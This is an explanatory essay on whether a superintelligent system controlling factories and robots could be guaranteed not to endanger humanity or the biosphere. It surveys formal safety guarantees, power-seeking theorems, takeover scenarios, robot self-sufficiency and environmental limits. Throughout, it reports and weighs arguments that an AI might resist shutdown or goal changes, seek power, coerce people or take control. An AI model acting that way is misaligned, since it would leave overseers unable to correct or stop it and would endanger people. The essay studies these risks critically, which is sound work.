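# Guaranteeing that a superintelligent system with robots will not endanger humanity or the biosphere

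## What a guarantee of safety would have to say

A guarantee of safety for an AI system is a justified claim, made before anyone deploys the system, that under stated assumptions a stated harm will not happen, or has at most a stated probability of happening over a stated time. Engineers make similar claims about aircraft and nuclear power plants. It is much less clear whether anyone could make one about a superintelligent system, which is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including science, engineering and strategy.

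Suppose a developer has built a superintelligent system and wants to let it run factories and robots. The system would design products, plan production and write the controllers, which are the programs that turn a machine's sensor readings into motor commands. Before the developer switches it on, a regulator asks for assurance that people and the biosphere (all living things on Earth and the conditions of air, water, soil and temperature they need) will survive. What would the developer have to provide?

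Companies are already manufacturing humanoid robots, one of the two parts of this scenario. A plant that opened in Liuzhou, China, in September 2026 can make 10,000 industrial humanoid robots a year, one every ten minutes, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026). Tesla has started making humanoid robots in California, and Elon Musk has told investors that they could be ready to ship to customers in 2027, as Owens reported in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026).

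AI developers' written statements so far are closer to warnings than to guarantees. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, told prospective shareholders in a filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned in the filing that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them ("align" here means to make a system's goals match what people intend). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring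 well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*.

### Three strengths of assurance

The strongest thing the developer could hand over is a proof. Formal verification means proving by logic, usually with a computer checking each step, that a system has a stated property in every case the model covers. Testing is different in kind, since a test shows what happened in the cases somebody tried. David Dalrymple, who set up a British research programme on such proofs, makes this point in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025): an AI system that must prove its code correct for all cases finds it much harder to cheat than one that only has to pass test cases. (ARIA is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds the programme.)

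A proof of safety applies only to what its model covers. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. As Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), they proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about a defective transistor in the computer that ran the software. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even a perfect proof about the code would not reduce the other 80%.

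A weaker form of assurance is an upper bound on a probability, for example "at most one chance in a million per year". If the assumptions hold, the true probability may be lower than the bound but cannot be higher. An estimate does not provide that limit. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the probability that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). His figure specifies a harm and a time span, but it is one person's judgement and includes no upper limit.

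A reasoned argument from evidence is weaker still. It uses test results, operating history and knowledge of how the parts work to make the case that the system is safe enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. One may infer that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that inference may no longer hold, because the car was tested in different traffic.

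Proofs, bounds and arguments from evidence overlap in practice. A good argument from evidence may end in a number, and a bound may rest partly on a proof. Whichever the developer offers, the regulator cannot judge it until the developer has specified which harm it covers, over what period, and under what assumptions.

A guarantee that leaves the harm vague is nearly worthless. "Humanity survives" would be true even if only a few thousand people were left, living in sealed shelters, and almost everything else had died, so a guarantee of human survival doesn't cover the biosphere.

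A guarantee has to state the time span it covers because small risks add up. Dalrymple and colleagues give the arithmetic in a footnote. If the description of the world behind a proof is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, then a system proved safe for n steps will stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is one day and ε is one in 100,000, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 96% over ten years and about 69% over a century.

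Dalrymple and colleagues note that in other safety-critical industries, the developer must list every assumption behind the claim that a system meets the required level of risk, and the regulator can then dispute any of them. The regulator can't dispute an assumption that was left off the list, and it may well be the false one.

### Meaning no harm and doing none

The regulator might instead hear that the system does not want to hurt anyone. That is a claim about the system's goals, but the regulator asked about deaths. A system can cause deaths without wanting to hurt anyone, and a system that does want to hurt people can be prevented from killing them.

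A system with no hostile aim may still kill people through a side effect that neither it nor anyone else was monitoring. It is also possible for a machine, such as a lift, to have no concern for people and be harmless because of where it is and what it can reach.

A system's goals are evidence, possibly strong evidence, about outcomes. A system that cared about people and was far more capable than they are might notice a dangerous side effect long before any human did, and stop. But to guarantee that it will not in fact cause our deaths, the developer needs further premises. The system must be able to foresee the effects that matter and correct them in time. Its goals must also survive every later change to its code and hardware, and carry over to every successor it builds, for as long as the guarantee runs. If that is decades or centuries, the guarantee depends heavily on this last premise.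 Good intentions can therefore be one assumption in a guarantee, but the developer must still support the claim about what happens to living things.

### The parts of a guaranteed safe system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains the most developed proposal for what the developer should hand over. It defines a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components together produce that guarantee. The safety specification is a precise statement, ideally mathematical, of which effects on the world are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model.

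Under this definition, the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too many possibilities rather than too few. The verifier must produce a quantitative result, not an informal argument from evidence. This result can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate of a bound that converges to the right value as the computer does more work.

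A small example shows how the components fit together. One wheeled robot carries pallets along warehouse aisles that people also use. The specification is that during an eight-hour shift the moving robot never touches a person.

The numbers in this world model are made up but plausible. The robot's top speed is 2 metres per second, and full braking slows it by at least 2 metres per second every second. Its sensor detects everyone within 10 metres and reports ten times a second. People walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. This last assumption allows every path a walking person could take, however unlikely, instead of predicting one, so the verifier must check the specification against all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way because an accurate and readable model of a human being is probably out of reach.

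The controller brakes fully whenever the sensor reports anyone within 4 metres, and keeps the robot still until the space is clear. The verifier looks for the worst case, in which a person is just beyond 4 metres at one report and walking straight towards the robot as it approaches at top speed. In the tenth of a second before the next report, each of them covers 0.2 metres, so the gap shrinks to 3.6 metres. Braking takes one second, during which the robot rolls 1 metre and the person walks 2, so the robot stops 0.6 metres from the person. If the person then walks into it, the specification still holds because the robot is not moving. Every other case is milder, so this arithmetic covers infinitely many possible encounters, which no series of test runs could do.

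If the sensor fails to detect someone in at most one shift in a million, the proof instead shows that the chance of a collision is at most one in a million per shift.

Dalrymple and colleagues also state the definition in symbols. A policy π, which in the warehouse is the controller, takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns its next action, or a probability for each possible action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It returns a set because some things, such as where a person will turn, have no known odds. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier V computes or estimates. A Guaranteed Safe AI system is the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, provided that V's result lies in the permissible range. For the warehouse,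 ψ could be the lowest probability, over everything people might do, that a shift passes without a collision, and the permissible range could be 0.999999 to 1.

This does not require anyone to understand how the AI works inside. A huge, unreadable neural network could choose the robot's routes, as long as every command must pass the verifier before it reaches the motors. This is a large part of the appeal for superintelligent systems, since people may never be able to read all of such a system's reasoning.

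The example also shows how a guarantee can fail. If water on the floor halves the robot's braking, the gap between the robot and the person shrinks by 6.4 metres before the robot stops, but the controller starts braking when they are only 4 metres apart. The guarantee also fails if someone steps out from behind a shelf 1 metre away, where the sensor could not see them. In both cases the proof's arithmetic is still correct, but the proof assumes dry floors and clear sight lines.

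For the developer with the factories, each component is far harder to supply. The specification has to cover every way people could be killed, as well as the destruction of the biosphere. The world model has to predict effects beyond the building, on the air, the water and the economy. The verifier has to check controllers that the superintelligent system may keep rewriting. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that all three are serious technical problems, and they grade possible specifications and world models by how much safety each would give.

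### Who thinks it can be done

Dalrymple and colleagues consider guarantees of this type a plausible goal, and a necessary one for sufficiently dangerous systems, because tests alone cannot give high enough confidence. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and one of Dalrymple's coauthors, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also includes "guaranteed safety by design" among its research directions.

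Expectations have changed even among supporters of this approach. ARIA's programme began in 2024 and aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, who is also one of the 17, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely and that the programme would start with cybersecurity. The reasons were politics and the speed of AI progress, and Ammann reported no failure of the mathematics.

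Other authors think a guarantee is impossible in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues argue from the theory of computation that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, disputes the popular reading of that result. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan find that, under strict definitions, a system cannot be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A separate argument, called substrate-needs convergence, holds that selection would over time lead self-sustaining machinery to create conditions that suit machines and kill organic life.

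Dickson's objection is more practical. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and for the physical world any guarantee can at best cover a rough approximation of it, over short periods. Dickson would object much less to people who used formal models only for rough estimates of failure rates, so the objection is aimed at the strongest of the three forms of assurance. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, likes formal verification but argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model and a specification only shift the problem to showing that the model matches reality.

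Writers also disagree about whether the danger is real. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill other people. That worry affects how a guarantee should be worded. If the robots kill because their owner told them to, the developer's claim is false if it ruled out people dying, but can still be true if it ruled out only the system turning on humanity.

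## How a goal could lead to factories and robots beyond human control

The developer with the factories would probably give the system an ordinary aim, such as making more products at lower cost. The argument that even this aim could endanger people starts from what a capable system needs to achieve almost any goal.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so letting someone switch it off is one of the worst things it could do, judged by that goal. It would try to get more computing power, energy and time because these would help it play, and its goal gives it no reason to care who gets hurt. It would also try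 to keep its goal from being changed, because a later version with a different goal might stop playing. Omohundro doesn't assume that the system fears death or wants power, only that it takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal, though that is a large assumption.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general claim, called instrumental convergence, in 2012. Some intermediate aims make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists better reasoning, better technology and basic resources such as space, matter and energy among these aims.

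### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) puts part of this argument into mathematical form. It uses Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent making choices. Each model has a finite set of states, and each action moves the agent from one state to another, sometimes with some randomness. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time. Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

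*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player can go left and die, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and one of the fruits gets it in the other four. Staying alive is therefore the best choice twice as often as dying, simply because two of the three outcomes require it. Being switched off resembles dying in this respect, since no other outcome can follow it.

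Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the value of the best policy starting in state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, E is the average over reward functions, and γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state can only receive that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3, so it has more power by this definition.

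The theorems generalise the counting. Suppose the futures open to the agent after one action include all those open after another, except that the states may have different names. Then, across all the ways of distributing any given set of rewards among the states, the first action leads to more power at least as often as the second. If the routes between states meet a further condition, the first action is also optimal at least as often. Therefore, for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many environments where shutdown is a dead end.

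The theorems cover only finite worlds that the agent observes completely, and policies that are exactly optimal. A trained robot controller doing real tasks cannot observe much of its world and is rarely optimal. The step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources away from others is a conjecture in the paper. The paper also states that it does not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

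Turner and Tadepalli close one of the gaps by showing that a decision procedure need not be optimal. It only needs to be "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to death converts into n different settings that lead to survival, with no overlaps, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. Even a procedure that picks at random meets this condition, though one that always picks death does not. But this result still only counts possible settings, and training does not choose settings at random. They also point out that rewarding a network during training does not ensure that it ends up pursuing the reward. They suggest that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, and so will eventually produce systems that seek power over people, but they explicitly label this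 as speculation.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either developers can make AI safe by offering it Dreamland, or the number of states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent will do. Thorstad makes a similar point about people. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could have had those two values swapped. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most of the possible orderings put a crime first, but that doesn't mean decent people are decent by luck.

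This seems right as a criticism of using the theorems as forecasts, but it doesn't give the developer a guarantee. That would require showing that this particular system, after its actual training, will accept being switched off.

### The case for expecting the worst

*The Problem*, the essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is probably the strongest current statement of the danger, and it doesn't depend on the theorems. Bensinger and colleagues argue that to be useful for long tasks in a world full of surprises, a system has to keep pursuing its goal whatever gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish already does this. It keeps playing to win and changes its plan as soon as the opponent interferes, all without feelings. If a system like this has to move a ball up a hill, a person who blocks the path is an obstacle just as a wall is, and so is anyone who tries to change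 the system's goal or shut it down.

They argue that today's training methods are unlikely to produce the goals that developers intend. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it produced people who like sweet and fatty food, including junk food that harms them. A superintelligent system indifferent to people could kill them by using the matter and energy they live on, by removing them because they might build a rival system, or by making the planet uninhabitable with waste and heat from its industry. In their view, being useful wouldn't protect us for long, since horses were useful only until there were cars. The institute's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

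Thorstad's main objection applies here as well. Showing that power would be useful to a system doesn't show that the system would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, as the argument requires. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Unintended goals also aren't always dangerous. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give human lives far too little weight, or value something else so highly that it outweighs them.

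Thorstad argues that known training failures don't show this, since many involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. Language models understand much more of what people mean. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

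That last piece of evidence is weak because, as Bensinger and colleagues point out, a system can answer an ethics test the way its developers want without having the values those answers express. But Thorstad's central point still holds. Stockfish has one goal and nothing to weigh against it, and the essay does not prove that a superintelligent system would be like that. A system can be persistent at a task and still stop when someone is about to get hurt. The essay gives good reasons to take the danger seriously, but much weaker reasons for a figure above 90%.

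Thorstad argues that nobody has established that such systems would pursue catastrophic amounts of power. Even so, the developer has to prove to the regulator that this system won't.

A commenter on the essay by Bensinger and colleagues objected instead that it relies on AI progress being very fast. How quickly a system could become dangerous depends partly on what it can do without people doing physical work for it.

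### Why robots matter

An AI system without robots depends on people to keep the power stations running, make new chips and replace whatever breaks, so it would soon stop working if it killed everyone. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note on neglected areas of AI safety, adds that AI can now cause physical harm mostly by acting through people, and that the most dangerous actions require several people to cooperate. Robots could replace people both in keeping the system running and in carrying out harmful actions.

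In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR proposed the "self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone in AI development in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first it would have to maintain and replace the equipment it runs on. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build housing and power sources for them. Later it would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with heat and pollution from its own industry.

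The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI system might be able to run power stations with robots, but if people still do that work and then all die, the system may not get robots into place before the grid fails. Cotra expects the gap between ability and deployment to be short, because AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own production.

An AI system's dependence on people is a real but limited safeguard. It deters only a system that foresees what would happen to it without them and has a reason to avoid that, and it would not prevent a fatal accident. Cotra notes that a system could also take control of the world while people still do the physical work, by manipulating or coercing them. The number of people it needs therefore matters a great deal. She guesses that today's AI population would need tens of millions. If that number fell to a few thousand,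 a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she places the milestone on a gradual scale. If all the people left farming today, output would fall by 100%, because tractors can't farm by themselves. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines could first keep it going without people, however badly. At "parity", removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Bare self-sufficiency is near the low end of this scale, and she thinks moving further up mainly requires installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

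### How long people will remain necessary

In 2026, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, debated the prospect of self-sufficient AI in the magazine *Asterisk*. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

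Lee is sceptical partly because he has seen working robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years earlier, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that travel at about four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. He wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots aren't everywhere, and he suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back.

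Much of Cotra and Lee's disagreement in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is about whether humanoid robots are limited by their bodies or their brains. Cotra leans towards brains. If she is right, better AI could make robots already in production useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. A human body also works for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't economically useful, however well it moves.

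Running factories also takes knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. Restarting the factories might take the rest of humanity decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems will be able to recover what is missing by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

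They also disagree about the profits. Lee doubts that replacing a chip plant's workers would make it run much faster, and expects that the routine jobs there are already mostly automated. Cotra thinks the gain would come from building more plants. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects, and plants that needed fewer scarce experts would be easier to build elsewhere.

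Lee's best argument may be about supply chains. In a modern economy, machines do 99% of some jobs, but people do the rest, and those people are scattered all over the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1%, that person has to be there. Someone also has to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will solve this, because training on a wide range of physical tasks will automate many of the leftover jobs at about the same time, much as training on a wide range of text taught AI models coding, conversation and essay writing together. Nobody has yet shown that this works for physical tasks on a similar scale.

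She also thinks a superintelligent system might do without humanoids by directing laboratory work and developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades. A guarantee based on the shortage of robots would have to exclude this possibility too.

### How fast machines could multiply

Once machines can do all the work of making machines, their number can grow without waiting for human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages of growth. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by advising each person in real time through cameras and phones. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. This stage needs no new robots, so it could come early. In the second, robots and other machines replace the workers, and factories build more factories. In the third,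 very small machines take over production, because small things, such as bacteria, can be built more quickly.

The speed of the second stage depends on the doubling time, which is the time the machines take to double in number. Forethought estimates it in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI that controls robots as well as people control their bodies. Each year, US manufacturers produce goods worth about half as much as their buildings and machines. If all these goods were new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Much better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

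The other estimate is based on how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot working day and night at twice an average worker's productivity would do about $240,000 worth of manual labour a year. If it cost about $100,000, it would earn that back in five months. But doubling all robots every five months would also mean building new factories in weeks, which would be extremely expensive. Forethought first lengthens the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, then shortens it to about one year or less because AI would replace the paid human thinking involved in building robots. The main text gives roughly a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years", so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

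The payback calculation does not account for wear, which is Lee's worry. If a robot takes five months to earn its replacement and lasts five months, the robot population never grows.

Small differences in doubling time have large consequences. Thirteen doublings would turn one million robots into about eight billion, roughly one for every person alive.

| Time per doubling | Time from one million to eight billion robots |
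|---|---|
| Six years, as in the most recent doubling of the world's robots | 78 years |
| One year | 13 years |
| One month | 13 months |

The doublings may also speed up, because production gets cheaper with experience. Forethought calculates that if robots improved at the same rate as the economy as a whole, their growth rate would double after every three doublings. Starting at one doubling a year, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and all 13 less than six years. This calculation ignores shortages of materials and energy. For an upper limit on speed, Forethought looks to animals such as rats, which can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies, which can do so in days.

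These numbers are closer to Lee's than they look. He allows 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the abilities of a human body to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. At one doubling a year, a million robots become a billion in ten years. So the larger dispute is about when this growth starts, which depends on when robots can take over people's work.

### Where robotics stands in 2026

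Factories worldwide were using a record five million industrial robots by the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association. They installed more than 600,000 robots that year, 11% more than in 2024. If the total kept growing by 9% a year, it would double in about eight years.

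The growth is uneven. China installed 354,000 robots, 59% of the world total and 20% more than in 2024, according to Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Popa's *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (2026) reports that installations in the European Union fell by 11%. Outside the factories, worldwide sales of professional service robots, which include transport and cleaning machines, rose by 24%, according to IFR's *Weltweiter Absatz professioneller Service-Roboter steigt um 24 Prozent*.

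Most industrial robots are arms that stay in one place and repeat a few movements, so five million of them are far from equivalent to five million workers. Humanoids are much rarer. Forethought estimated that fewer than 100,000 had ever been produced, so reaching even the one million in the table would take more than three doublings of that total. The plant in Liuzhou would need a century to build a million at its current capacity.

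General-purpose robot control is improving, though Cotra cites only modest evidence from the year before the debate, Google DeepMind's videos of robots that keep working when their surroundings change slightly. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* reports better robot hands and rapid progress in models that connect vision and language to movement. It also cites the research group Epoch AI, which found that the largest models for handling objects use only about 1% as much computing power in training as the leading models in other fields. Developers seem to be short of data about physical tasks rather than computing power, and that shortage could ease quickly because every working robot can collect more data.

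Counting humanoid robots may be the wrong way to watch for an industrial explosion. Eric Drexler's *Toward deep automation* argues that mass production relies on chains of simple, specialised machines. If a product requires 1,000 separate motions, a line of 1,000 devices that each make one motion can do the work of 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line produces 1,000 times as much for the same money. Drexler expects the breakthrough to come when AI designs such machines, along with the parts and tools to build them, because design is now a costly bottleneck.

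He considers the jobs that need human-like hands and improvisation, such as assembling a one-off machine, the hardest to automate and the least important, since they come up rarely. Rare jobs do matter less for output, but they can matter as much as common ones for self-sufficiency, because a production line that stops once a month for a repair only a person can make still needs that person. Industry could therefore use specialised machinery to expand enormously and still need people, much as Lee expects. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain behind AI, from mines to power stations, and track how many people it could lose before the AI systems were affected.

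## How machine industry could damage the biosphere

As long as machine industry needs human workers, whoever runs it has a reason to keep those workers alive and fed. That reason doesn't apply to coral reefs or most forest insects. A superintelligent system could spare people for years because it needed their labor, while its factories ruined what people and other species need to live.

Estimates of harm from AI often leave out other species. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems seized power against their developers' intentions, about half of all living people would die, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He gives no such figure for other species, but he notes that a system with a slight preference for keeping people alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while housing the survivors in a shelter.

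In *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?*, Torres (2022) argues that superintelligence is fundamentally an environmental risk, because the reasoning that predicts human extinction also predicts the loss of the whole biosphere. For example, a system told to cure cancer might turn the planet into laboratories. Torres, a philosopher, wants a protest movement against superintelligence like the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The cancer example assumes that a system takes its instructions literally and weighs nothing else against them, which Thorstad disputes. But Torres also makes a comparison that doesn't depend on this assumption, to climate change, which large numbers of people caused by burning fuel for ordinary reasons.

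### Heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People used just over 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That is an average of about 19 terawatts (19 trillion watts). Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight, based on the inputs to a simple model of the planet's temperature in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024). So our energy use currently adds less than 0.02% to the heat from the Sun.

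Six doublings would multiply energy use by 64, to about 1,200 terawatts, or 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero, so a surface must become about a quarter of 1% hotter to radiate 1% more heat. Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin (15°C), so it would rise by about 0.7 degrees.

The real warming would probably be greater, because this calculation leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, for example, which traps more heat. As Balbi and Lingam note, waste heat now adds only 0.04 watts per square metre, against 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have put into the air. After six doublings it would add about 2.4, nearly as much as those gases do now. The same model gives these figures for further growth:

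| Doublings of energy use | Terawatts | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,200 | 1% | 0.7°C |
| 9 | 9,700 | 8% | 5.6°C |
| 10 | 19,000 | 16% | 11°C |
| 12 | 78,000 | 64% | 38°C |

Balbi and Lingam cite ecological models in which rapid warming of about 6 degrees could collapse biodiversity worldwide. At 12 degrees of warming, heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans. At around 42 degrees, the planet could lose much of its water. Biodiversity might therefore collapse about one doubling of energy use before heat drove people out of large regions.

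At 2025's growth rate of 1.7%, six doublings would take about 250 years. At one doubling a year, which Forethought considers possible for robots, they would take six years. But machine industry would first have to grow to the size of today's economy. If eight billion robots each drew a kilowatt, they would use 8 terawatts, less than half of what people use now. Factories and computers would have to grow far beyond the scale of one robot per person before waste heat became dangerous.

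The table applies to fission and fusion, which release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) treats solar and wind power as safe in this respect because they only redirect energy already flowing through the environment. That is nearly right, since most of the light that falls on a solar panel would have warmed the planet anyway, but panels are dark and also absorb light that Earth would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfectly black and perfectly efficient panel would add heat equal to 30% of the power it supplied. Real panels waste much of the light, so supplying the same power takes more panels and adds more heat.

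### Land, water, minerals and air

Solar power heats the planet less but takes up more land. To supply 1,200 terawatts, panels that turned 20% of the light into electricity would have to cover about 18 million square kilometres, more than the area of Russia, even if no air or cloud blocked the light. Eric Drexler warned in 1986, in a passage quoted in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000), that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real ones. A system could also freeze Earth without touching it by enclosing the Sun in solar collectors, as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out in *But why would the AI kill us?*

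Factories also need water for cooling, and mines destroy whatever lives above the ore. Living things are also a raw material for machines made largely of carbon. According to Freitas, carbon makes up about 23% of living matter by weight but only 0.03% of the Earth's crust. Seawater and the methane under the seabed each hold far more carbon than all living things do, but living matter supplies both carbon and energy.

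Burning all of that living matter would use only 0.5% of the oxygen in the air, so animals wouldn't suffocate. The carbon is a bigger problem, because Freitas's estimates imply that the fire would release about twice as much as the atmosphere now holds, and few plants would be left to absorb it. Some of the carbon would dissolve in the sea and make the water more acidic.

Ordinary industrial pollution may be the most likely of these routes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Soares that by-products wrecking the climate were a much more plausible danger than collectors around the Sun. In *The Problem*, MIRI suggests that heat and waste from self-replicating machinery could make Earth uninhabitable "within a few months". Heat alone could do this only if industry grew very fast. Ten doublings of today's energy use in three months would mean one every nine days, much faster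 than factories grow. Poisonous waste could have the same effect with much less growth, depending on what the machines made.

### Machines that consume living matter

Machines that grew as fast as insects or bacteria would have to be very small. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the worry about machines that copy themselves using material from the natural environment to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson. The result is popularly called "grey goo". Freitas calls it ecophagy, the eating of the living environment, and his 2000 paper tries to calculate how quickly it could happen.

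The smallest machine Robert Freitas considers plausible has about 70 million atoms, with two tiny arms and a simple computer, and copies itself in 100 seconds. Living things contain enough carbon for roughly a trillion tonnes of such machines. A single machine and its copies would reach that mass after about 109 doublings, or three hours. Drifting on the wind, the machines would need about a month to reach the whole planet from a single place, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced places.

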